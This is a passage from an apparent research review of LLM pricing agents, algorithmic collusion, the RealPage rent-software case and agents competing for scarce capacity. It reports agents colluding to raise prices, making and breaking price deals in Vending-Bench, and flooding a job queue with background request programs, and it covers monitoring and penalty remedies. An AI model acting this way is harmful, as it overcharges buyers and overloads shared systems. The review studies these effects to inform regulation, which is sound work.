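Competing shops will often buy their pricing tools from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in the same kind of market and ran them on the cheapest models of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash. Of the 11 mixes tested, four used a single model, six split the sellers evenly between two models, and one gave each seller a different model. Lee ran each mix 20 times, for 200 rounds per run, with a shortened version of the profit prompt. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

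| Sellers | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned little because they charged too much. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to around 3, where most customers buy nothing, and on average buyers were worse off than under a monopoly. Because profits were low, the profit index alone would make this market look competitive. Sellers in some Gemini markets also charged too much. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00, and in 4 of 20 runs all the sellers stayed there.

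Opening prices also help explain the mixed markets. Claude agents always opened at 2.50. Both models then lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and barely changed them afterwards. Gemini's prices were the highest at the start and were still the highest when they settled. Markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached an index of 0.73, well above the 0.48 average of the two single-model markets. Claude with DeepSeek scored below the equivalent average. These comparisons are uncertain. After Lee corrected for making seven of them, only the market with all four models differed reliably from its single-model counterparts, and only on one of two tests.

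When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini raised the price but DeepSeek profited more. The Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79, and the lower price gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. An authority that went after the price leader would therefore be targeting the one that gained least among the three models that can hold a stable price.

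DeepSeek kept its advantage because its rivals rarely cut their prices in response. When a rival newly undercut them after the first 30 rounds, Gemini agents lowered their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that punishment keeps prices high, and looks more like the critics' account of Q-learning, in which sellers stop looking for a better price once they have found an acceptable one. The agents' notes are also inconclusive. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53% of their entries and Claude agents in 4%, yet Claude sellers kept prices much higher when each model had a market to itself. The link that Fish and colleagues found within GPT-4 therefore does not hold between models.

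Keppo and colleagues think that variety often protects buyers and suggest that regulators encourage it. Lee finds no general benefit. The mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study varied. Keppo and colleagues mostly kept the same model and changed the agents' goals or information, while Lee changed only the model. In the test closest to Lee's, Keppo and colleagues paired a large model with a small one and also found no benefit from the mix. Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors, whose work Lee summarises, studied a game where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. They too found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

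Buyers seem to gain when some seller has a reason to undercut its rivals or cannot follow their prices. Using different brands of model does not guarantee either condition. The strongest evidence for variety comes from Lee's market with all four models, where prices ended near the competitive level in half of the runs. But a market with two providers can be worse for buyers than a market with one if one of the two starts with high prices.

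### One model, two designs

A seller also has to decide how to connect the model to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that this choice can switch the same model from colluding to competing. They used Gemini 3 Flash in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each unit costs a seller 0.10, and no customer pays more than 0.36. With two sellers, competitive prices range from 0.10 to about 0.13.

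Their *raw-history* design follows Fish and colleagues. In every round, the agent reads a list of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices, and sets one price. In their *summary* design, the agent decides only every 25 or 50 rounds. It reads a table showing how each of its own past prices performed, with no information about the rival's prices. It then assigns a probability to each of 21 possible prices, and a program draws each round's price from that distribution until the next decision.

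When both sellers used the raw-history design, customers kept 15% of the gains from trade. When both used the summary design, customers kept 95%.

To see which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to Calvano and colleagues' market and changed parts of the raw-history design one at a time. They measured the result with a price-based version of the profit index. Asking the models for probabilities instead of a single price left the index near 1. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved it, as did replacing the list of rounds with a summary. The full summary design lowered it to 0.13. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the order of the effects is more reliable than their size.

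The agents' notes fit this explanation. When agents could see raw histories and their rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war or restore a high price. When agents saw summaries instead and could not see their rival's prices, only 3% to 6% of their notes discussed the rival. Those agents wrote about which of their own prices had sold well, and in this market a seller that looks only for its best-selling price keeps lowering its price.

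An authority that read only the prompts would miss these differences. The 50-round version of the summary design had the same profit-first goal and model as the raw-history design, yet its agents competed. The authority would also have to check what the agents see, in what form, and how often they decide.

Testing the whole system against a copy of itself would still not be enough. Bichler and colleagues set a raw-history agent against a variant of the summary design that chose new probabilities every round. In one run, with both agents seeing each other's prices, the market price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 rounds, almost the maximum. The summary agent sometimes priced one step below its rival and took 66% of the profit. In another run, they hid the rival's prices from the summary agent, and the price still averaged 0.26. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens, but they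 show that limits on information that lower prices in one market may not do so in another.

A well-chosen rival can also push prices down. Bichler and colleagues paired the raw-history agent with a fast learning program that calculated, from the prices it saw, what every alternative price would have earned. The program kept its price just below the agent's high price and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the agent abandoned its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

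### Agents that can make deals

In the experiments so far, agents could influence one another only through prices. Real agents may also have email or a chat channel, and an agreement reached there is the kind of evidence that courts look for in price-fixing cases. Anthropic has studied the effect of a private channel by having three to eight agents play a pricing game with and without one.

Agents have also made and broken price deals in a simulated business. In the Vending-Bench contest run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, the agents operate competing vending machines and can contact one another. Fish and colleagues cite Andon Labs' own account, *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), as a reason to think that collusion in real markets could go further than in their price-only experiment.

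Sellers that can talk to each other can agree on a price without slow trial and error, but each can still gain by undercutting the others afterwards, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If one of them breaks the agreement, buyers may get somewhat lower prices.

### Warnings, penalties and an extra seller

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller market, with seven runs for each combination of remedy and prompt. Without a remedy, agents given the profit prompt reached a price index of 0.57, while agents given the volume prompt ended slightly below the competitive price. The remedies therefore mattered mainly for the profit prompt.

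The easiest remedy to apply was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. It lowered the index to 0.24, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of the seven runs.

A hidden penalty worked better. Garra subtracted it from each agent's profit and showed the agents only the reduced profit. The penalty grew with the agent's accumulated overcharging and with the chance of detection, which depended on how high prices were. The index fell to 0.08, but three runs remained above the competitive price. Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear evidence that they had recognised the rule. To use this penalty in a real market, an authority would have to know the competitive price, which is already known in a simulation. Real fines also come long after the overpriced sales, so an agent might never connect the two.

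The largest effect came from adding a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47. The two language-model sellers then charged 1.33 on average, below the competitive price of 1.38 for a market with such a seller. The third seller's prices were not especially low, but it took customers from the other two and did not react to what they did. An authority could not realistically run a seller in every market, but the result supports the usual policy of making it easy for new firms to enter.

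Instructions against collusion have had different effects in different studies. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors found that a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion in a game where agents chose quantities, while outside enforcement did. Few firms would keep an instruction that removed nearly all their margin, and an authority would struggle to check whether they had. A remedy based on prompt wording would also need to be retested with every new model.

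Online platforms have another option, because they control some of the information that sellers receive. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms give pricing agents delayed or summarised market data instead of raw price histories. This would be easier to enforce than rules about prompts, but many online shops post their prices publicly, so a seller could collect them and rebuild the withheld history.

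### What is unknown about real shops

No one has yet measured how language-model agents affect prices in a real market. Keppo and colleagues note that these systems are too new to have produced much public data. Firms are adopting them anyway. Delta has said that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares, and in September 2026 Anthropic released a blueprint for merchant agents that can prepare price changes for a person to approve.

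The experiments leave out that approval step. A manager might reject a price that has been stuck far too high for weeks, but might also be pleased with the high profits and leave the agent alone. The simulated sellers also have one product each, unlimited stock and customers who all follow the same formula. A real shop with unsold goods has a strong reason to cut prices whatever its rivals do.

The standard test market may also appear in the models' training data, since most of these experiments use the demand formula and numbers from Calvano and colleagues' well-known paper. Fish and colleagues raise the possibility that models learn to price this way from published work on collusion, including their own. Tests in markets unlike the published ones would help show whether the models are working out a strategy or repeating one from their training data.

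The closest field evidence concerns AI pricing in general and does not separate language models from older software. According to Fish and colleagues, a 2026 study by Adams and co-authors found that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than other firms. Adoption may not have caused the difference, since successful firms may be more likely to buy such tools. To study language models in the way German petrol stations were studied, researchers would need to know which model each shop used, what data it received and what its instructions were.

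## Competing sellers that use the same pricing software

Many American landlords who compete for the same tenants price their apartments with the same program. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents every day. RealPage estimates that it has at least 80% of the market for such software. The complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) is the most detailed public account of how the software worked, though the allegations never went to trial.

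### From private leases to a recommended rent

RealPage's main programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, covered about 3 million apartments, and the company had private data on over 16 million across all its products. Every night the two programs collected the rent (after discounts) and length of each landlord's signed leases, upcoming vacancies, and the number of people who had visited or applied. Competitors can find asking rents online, but not these figures, and renewal rents never appear in public.

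The newer program turned the data into a rent in five steps:

1. Three or four times a year, RealPage fitted models of supply and demand to millions of leases from many landlords.
2. For each building, the program picked similar buildings nearby and worked out the lowest and highest rents they charged for comparable apartments.
3. It compared the building's new leases with a forecast and recommended a change if they were off track. It also recommended a change if rents at the similar buildings had moved.
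4. To decide the size of the change, it estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each rent, partly from competitors' leases.
5. It adjusted the rent for each apartment's features and for the date the lease would end. If too many leases would end at the same time, it charged more for leases ending then. It never charged less for leases ending in quiet periods.

The building's manager reviewed the recommendations every morning. The manager could accept them all at once but had to give a business reason for each rejection, and a RealPage adviser who disagreed could go to the manager's superior. Landlords could also let the program apply its recommendations automatically, with default limits on price changes of 3% a day and 8% a week.

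According to the complaint, landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023, where accepting meant that the final rent was within 1% of the recommended rent. The complaint also states that over 85% of final rents were within 5%, but the wider measure probably overstates the program's influence. If most recommended changes were smaller than 5%, a manager who ignored them all and kept the previous day's rent would still have been within 5% of most recommendations.

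### How rents could rise without a conversation

The program would not recommend a rent below the lowest one at similar buildings, but it could recommend one above the highest. Suppose the cheapest similar apartments nearby rent for $1,400. A landlord with many empty apartments might earn more by filling them at $1,350, but the program would not recommend that rent. If every landlord followed the program, the lowest rent in the area could rise but not fall.

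The private data also made quiet discounts less rewarding because, as in the two-seller examples, a price cut gains little if rivals react at once. A landlord who offers a free month can normally win tenants before competitors notice. With RealPage, the lower rent entered the shared data the same night, and the software's recommendations to competitors could change in response.

A program that learns from periods when rents rose together may also underestimate how many tenants a building would lose by raising its rent alone. If one building raises its rent by $50, some tenants move next door, but if all the nearby buildings do the same, most tenants stay because they have nowhere cheaper to go.

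The landlords also shared pricing information directly with each other. According to the complaint, a director at Camden asked Greystar in 2020 how much it was raising renewal rents, and Greystar's director replied with its plans for the next quarter as well. Such exchanges strengthen the legal case against the landlords, but they make it harder to tell how much of any rent increase came from the software.

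### Estimates of the effect on rent

RealPage told landlords that its software helped them outperform their competitors by 2% to 7%. ProPublica reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. Neither figure isolates the effect of coordination. Software that only helped landlords judge demand would also raise their revenue, and rents in the area may have been rising anyway.

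Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate the two effects. They identified which management companies had adopted pricing software and matched those companies to data on their buildings. Compared with other buildings in the same market, those using the software raised rents in booms and lowered them in downturns, which is consistent with better forecasting. They then estimated how renters choose between buildings and tested whether the rents were better explained by each building maximising its own profit or by users of the same software maximising their joint profit. The joint-profit explanation fitted better, and implied that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each apartment.

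In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers used a similar approach and put the cost at about $70 a month for each apartment priced this way, or $3.8 billion in 2023. Both estimates rely on a model of what rents would have been under competition. If the model is wrong about landlords' costs or renters' alternatives, a landlord who has only stopped charging too little can look like one who is colluding.

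### What counts as an agreement

The Sherman Act punishes agreements rather than high prices themselves. Iacobucci (2024) notes that competitors who agree to rely on a particular pricing algorithm already break the law. There is a gap in the law when each seller buys the program separately. Each then has a contract with the software company, which lawyers call a *vertical* agreement, but may have no *horizontal* agreement with its competitors. Courts treat horizontal price-fixing as illegal in itself, but they judge most vertical agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

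Plaintiffs can try to prove an agreement among the sellers with a *hub-and-spoke* theory, in which the software company is the hub and the sellers are the spokes. They must show that the sellers had an understanding with one another through the hub. Two federal appeals courts have ruled on suits against hotels that used software from Cendyn.

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of a suit against Las Vegas hotels. Judge Bea's opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) held that the plaintiffs had no valid claim merely because competing hotels had independently bought licences for the same pricing software. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the plaintiffs wanted courts to apply the rule of reason whenever competitors hire the same provider and prices then rise. The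 judges refused because the plaintiffs also had to show that the licences themselves restrained competition.

In July 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and nearby states, revived *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels, and sent it back to the trial court (McKee, 2026). The trial court had found no allegation that the hotels' pricing software combined their private data. The appeals judges read the complaint as alleging that the software processed each hotel's private data along with its competitors' (Holland & Knight, 2026). The ruling lets the case proceed but is not a finding that the hotels colluded.

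The two courts answered different questions, although law firms describe their rulings as a split. The Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their claim of a conspiracy among the hotels by the time of the appeal, so the Ninth Circuit considered only the software licences. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* calls the Atlantic City decision the first from an appeals court to directly address a hub-and-spoke claim about pricing algorithms. A future court could follow both rulings by finding that competitors don't violate antitrust law merely by buying the same software, but may violate it by knowingly feeding private data into a shared program.

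### The RealPage settlements

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. It argued that each landlord had agreed with RealPage to share private data and to use the software as designed, knowing that competitors were doing the same. The two sides proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a judge approved it in May 2026. As WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports, it does not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the main terms:

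- **Recommendations.** The software must base each rent on the owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions. For example, a building without two years of records may borrow data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area if its own owner has nothing comparable.
- **Training.** RealPage may train its models only on private data that are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. It may not train them on rents, except for renewal offers in one model that predicts whether tenants will stay.
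- **Geography.** Existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas. New models may not distinguish between parts of the country at all.
- **Limits on changes.** The software must be able to go below the lowest competing rent by the same percentage as it can go above the highest, and the landlord must choose that percentage.
- **Acceptance.** RealPage may not require or reward acceptance, and each landlord must set its own limits for automatic changes.

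A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can inspect the code. The settlement lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

These terms deal with the hidden discounts and the one-way limit, but competing landlords can still use the same method on the same public listings. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted by Common Dreams, called the deal a sham, arguing that fixing prices with public data is still price-fixing. He is right if the landlords have an agreement, but his argument does not settle whether using the same software amounts to one.

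Nine states are still suing RealPage. Perlman (2026) reports in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* that a federal court refused to dismiss their claims around the start of October 2026. Later that month, another federal judge approved settlements between renters and 41 property companies. The settlements total $359.9 million, according to Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, which also reports that the companies deny wrongdoing and that the renters' case against RealPage itself continues. Divided among the 3 million apartments that the programs covered, the money would come to about $120 per apartment, less than five months of the overcharge that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated.

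### New laws in California and New York

California amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, effective January 2026. The law now defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, and it forbids coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. At the outset of a case, plaintiffs no longer have to present facts that tend to rule out independent action.

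In *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks the Ninth Circuit was wrong and that California's coercion rule would have changed the result. The second claim is doubtful because, as Hovenkamp also notes, the Las Vegas hotels usually followed the recommendations but did not have to. The easier standard for starting a lawsuit may matter more, because it would help plaintiffs get far enough to see the companies' internal documents.

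New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It targets software that collects rents or lease data from two or more owners, processes the data and recommends rents. Landlords break the law if they use such software knowingly or with reckless disregard. The law applies to public as well as private data, so it goes further than the federal settlement. RealPage sued the state in November 2025, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech.

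### Whether using the same program should be enough

One argument for wider liability is that renters suffer the same harm whether their landlords agree on rents in person or use the same pricing software. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* warns that the Las Vegas ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny as the software becomes more common. Breyer's old objection that courts cannot order a firm to ignore its competitors also has less force here, because a court can order a software company to stop using competitors' private data or to remove a one-way limit, as the RealPage settlement does.

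The casinos argue that many businesses may separately choose the same service, according to Law360's *Karen Cornish-Adebiyi, et al v. Caesars Entertainment Inc, et al*. Competition depends on sellers watching one another's posted prices, so a broad ban on using public data could prevent ordinary price-matching. Shared software can also be useful. RealPage says its use of data has lowered rents and reduced vacancies, and Calder-Wang and Kim found that adopters lowered rents in downturns relative to other buildings.

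Intent is also a problem. The owner of one small building may not know whose data the program uses or how it sets its limits, yet could owe three times the damages if a private plaintiff sues and wins. One solution is to hold the software company liable for the program's design, and its customers liable only if they knew the program used their competitors' private data. This rule would cover much of what the RealPage complaint alleges, but not a program that keeps prices high using only public data.

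### Cao and Hu's model of a shared adviser

Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, study whether a language model could coordinate sellers without collecting private data for that purpose. Two sellers ask the same pre-trained model whether to charge a high or a low price, and both follow its advice. A number r between 1 and 2 measures how profitable high prices are. With r = 1.5, the profits are:

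| | Other charges high | Other charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge high** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Charge low** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

If two sellers both charge the high price, each earns 2r. If both charge the low price, each earns 2. If their prices differ, the high-priced seller earns r and the low-priced one earns 2 + r. When r = 1.5, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a seller earns 0.5 more by charging the low price whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both charged the high price.

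Two parameters describe the language model. Its *propensity* θ is the probability that it currently favours high prices, and this preference is the same for both sellers. Its *output fidelity* ρ is the probability that its advice to a given seller matches the preference. Mismatches occur independently for each seller, so the two sometimes get different advice. When the model favours high prices and ρ is 0.85, it advises both sellers to set high prices with probability 0.85², or about 0.72.

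After each batch of rounds, the provider retrains the model on the results. It compares the average profit of sellers who charged the high price with that of sellers who charged the low price, then moves θ towards the more profitable advice.

This comparison is misleading when the sellers tend to get the same advice. With θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85, a seller told to price high usually faces a competitor told the same and earns 2.62 on average, while a seller told to price low usually faces another low price and earns 2.38. Retraining therefore makes high prices more likely, even though any one seller would have earned more by charging less. If ρ is only 0.7, the sellers get different advice more often. The averages become 2.37 for high and 2.63 for low, and retraining makes high prices less likely.

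High prices can last only if ρ is above a threshold:

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2-r}{r}}\right)$$

At the threshold, the sellers get the same advice with probability 1/r. For r = 1.5, they are above the threshold if they get the same advice more than two-thirds of the time, which requires ρ above 0.789. Below the threshold, retraining always leads to low prices.

Above that threshold, the result depends on where the model starts. With ρ = 0.85 and large batches of data, the model ends up favouring low prices if θ starts below 0.154, but θ settles at 0.846 if it starts above 0.154. θ stops there because a seller who is told "low" when nearly everyone else is told "high" earns 3.5, which pulls θ back down. Each seller then charges the high price about 74% of the time, and the occasional low prices make the pattern harder to detect. If ρ is exactly 1, the sellers always get the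 same advice and θ rises to 1.

Smaller batches make the outcome depend more on chance. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations for each batch size, starting from θ = 0.5 with ρ = 0.85. Prices ended up high in 15% of runs when the model retrained after every round, 70% when it retrained after every 4 rounds, 95% after every 16 and 100% after every 64. Firms turn down a language model's randomness to get consistent prices, and providers retrain rarely because it is expensive. Both habits make high prices more likely in Cao and Hu's model.

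### Does a popular language model play RealPage's part?

In experiments, language-model sellers can keep prices high without any retraining, so high prices do not require Cao and Hu's feedback loop. The loop also needs a provider that sees sellers' prices and profits and trains its model to raise profits. Cao and Hu point out that Google and Anthropic use some conversations for training by default, but those defaults apply to consumer accounts, and a firm would normally run a pricing tool under a business contract. A provider could also break the loop by calculating what a seller would have earned at the other price, which worked on Banchio and Mantegazza's programs.

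Shared models can hurt buyers even without the loop. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) models firms whose algorithms make similar predictions because they use similar data or the same pre-trained model. The paper finds that consumers do worse as the predictions become more correlated.

A general-purpose model still lacks most of what made RealPage powerful. It normally has no access to competitors' current leases or sales, does not set minimum prices for them, and does not come with an adviser who questions managers when they disagree. Two shops that separately open accounts with the same provider would also probably fall into the legal gap, since they have no agreement with each other and do not pool private data.

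The resemblance is closer when one company advises competing sellers and can also see what they sell. Cao and Hu report that Alibaba already uses a language model to recommend prices to sellers on Xianyu, its second-hand marketplace. If such a company trained its model on sellers' profits, a ban on training with prices would stop the feedback loop, but a rule like RealPage's 12-month limit would not, because the loop can run on old data.

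Cao and Hu's revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026), argues that prices would fall if sellers used more varied providers, if the advice included some randomness, or if sellers followed it less often. In the example with r = 1.5, even perfectly consistent advice fails to sustain high prices if each seller ignores it and picks at random more than about 42% of the time. Few sellers would choose to price at random that often. Using different providers is more practical, but Lee's experiments showed no general benefit, perhaps because models from different companies can start out with similar pricing tendencies.

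## Agents competing for limited capacity

Agents that share a charging station, a wireless channel or a computing service each do best by requesting it when the others don't. A round in which demand exceeds capacity is an *overload*, and in many systems it leaves no agent with good service. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao et al., 2026) mentions a real case in which AI crawlers competing to download training data sent so much traffic to small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down.

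### A forecast that defeats itself

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), the economist W. Brian Arthur described the basic problem using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Every week, 100 people decide separately whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, and people know only how many came in past weeks. Any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong, because they will all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

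Arthur then simulated people who use different forecasts. He wrote several dozen simple rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and gave each person a random handful of them. Each person followed whichever of their own rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept swinging but averaged 60, because the mix of rules in use corrected itself. If 70% of those rules predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would come, and people would start switching to rules that predicted about 30.

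This works only if the rules differ enough. If every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week. Arthur leaves readers to work out the case where everyone has the same set of rules. Everyone sees the same attendance figures, so they would agree on which rule had been most accurate, and attendance would be either 0 or 100. Copies of one language model that read the same history are close to this case.

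*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) reduced the problem to what is now called the *minority game*. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less popular side win a point. With 1,001 players, up to 500 can win in a round, but only one wins if everyone else picks the other side. Players remember which side won in the last few rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible memory. If players remember three rounds, each table has 2³ = 8 entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. Each player draws a few strategies at random and uses the one that would have scored best so far.

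Players with longer memories shared the points better, although the rules did not require them to cooperate. Players did worse when they had more strategies to choose from, because they switched too often. Challet and Zhang then repeatedly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best. The swings shrank over time when they also changed one of the copy's strategies at random. With exact copies, the population filled with clones of a successful player and wasted a huge number of points.

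### Seven small models and a few places

Agents that ignore the past and choose at random provide a useful benchmark. Suppose seven agents share two places, and each tries to get one with probability 2/7, so that average demand is exactly two. An overload occurs if three or more try:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^7 - 7\cdot\tfrac{2}{7}\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^6 - 21\left(\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^5 \approx 1 - 0.095 - 0.266 - 0.319 = 0.32$$

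The three subtracted terms are the probabilities that zero, one or two agents try. About 32% of rounds end in overload, and in another 36% at least one place stays empty.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, compared this benchmark with seven agents built on small language models, for capacities from one to six. In every round, each model reads the last ten demand figures as a string of digits and assigns a probability to each possible next digit. Separate code adds up the probabilities of all the digits that don't exceed capacity. The sum, x, is the model's estimate of the chance that there will be no overload. Each agent also has a disposition p between 0 and 1, and the code makes it request a place with probability

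$$p\,x + (1-p)(1-x)$$

An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite. If x is 0.3, the first agent requests a place 30% of the time and the second 70%. An agent scores a point if it requests a place and there is no overload, or if it holds back and there is one. Otherwise it loses a point.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. identical agents that request at random, with probability equal to capacity divided by seven
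2. identical models whose dispositions change with experience
3. different models that always follow their own forecasts
4. different models whose dispositions change with experience
5. the same as level 4, except that agents also join groups with similar dispositions.

Johnson calculated the results for the first two levels and simulated the other three, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity. With fewer than four places, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 had the most. With four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, and with five or six they had almost no overloads. The order reversed when capacity was about half the population, as it also did with 11 and 15 agents.

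Johnson attributes the reversal to the size of the groups that act together. At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. A group of three can't fit into two places, so it causes an overload whenever it acts. Four places can hold one group and the loner.

Bloc size also affects how much demand swings. If each bloc acts as a unit, independently of the others, the variance of total demand is proportional to the sum of the squared bloc sizes. That sum is 7 for seven separate agents, 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for the usual split, and 49 for a single herd. Johnson argues that grouping helps when places are scarce because it prevents larger herds. In the test with 15 agents, grouping lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points with six places but raised it by 8.9 points with ten.

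Average demand probably matters more than the blocs, though. At levels 4 and 5, the dispositions start evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If the models agree on x, expected demand is 3.5x + 3.5(1 − x), which is 3.5 whatever the forecast or the capacity. Seven agents flipping fair coins have the same average demand, and they produce a similar reversal without any models, learning or blocs:

| Places | Overloads if each agent requests with probability places/7 (level 1) | Overloads if each agent flips a fair coin |
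|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

When there was only one place, the level 5 agents overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, close to the coin flippers' 94%. The level 1 agents did well when capacity was scarce because their designer set their request rate from the true capacity, which agents at the other levels never saw. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of matching demand to capacity than about the effect of intelligence.

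Johnson also reports that some agents do well while the system fails. When there was only one place, followers at level 5 scored in 84% of rounds. But a request could succeed only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so the followers earned most of their points by not making a request.

The models had between 124 million and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Johnson defends this choice as realistic for devices that run a model locally without a reliable connection. The models only forecast digits. Outside code turned the forecasts into actions and imposed the rule for forming groups, so the results can't show what an agent would do if it knew the rules and could reason about them.

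### Do more capable models do worse?

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested large commercial models that were given the number of agents and the capacity and made their own decisions. With four agents and two places, more than two agents requested a place in 72.5% of rounds for the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 53.8% for the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). If each agent had requested a place at random half the time, this would have happened in 31.25% of rounds.

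An engineer would want the agents to match the random benchmark, but their instructions were to maximise their own score. Suppose the other three agents flip coins. An agent that requests a place scores if at most one of the others does too, which happens half the time. An agent that holds back scores only if all three others request, which happens one time in eight, so it does better to request every time. If all four agents use the same probability, they reach an equilibrium when each requests about 65% of the time, which produces overloads in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this level, so only the larger ones did clearly worse than self-interest would predict.

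Even that difference may not come from capability, because the 43 runs also varied the personalities in the prompts and how the researchers added randomness. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these could account for some of the gap. Personality had a much larger effect than model size. In runs where three large-model agents competed for one place, overloads occurred in 25% of rounds when every agent had a cautious personality, 81% when they all expected trends to continue and 89% when they were all optimists. The agents' choices in these runs were almost uncorrelated, so the optimists caused overloads mainly by asking too often rather than by acting in unison.

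Two of the published figures also can't both be right unless they come from different runs. An overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so with overloads in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent would have contributed to one in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a cluster whose members contributed in only 21% of rounds on average.

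The study is good evidence that capable models don't automatically share a resource well, but weak evidence that capability makes them worse at sharing. Some newer models did well at choosing differently from their own copies in the matching and differing games that Sinishaw and colleagues ran.

### Flooding a job queue

Agents that can send unlimited requests can do more damage than agents limited to one per round. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per job.

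Suppose ten agents each send one request a second and the system picks requests at random, so each agent gets a tenth of the slots. An agent that switches to 30 requests a second gets 30 out of every 39 slots, or 77%. Once all ten have switched, each is back to a tenth, but the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and agents running different models would face it too.

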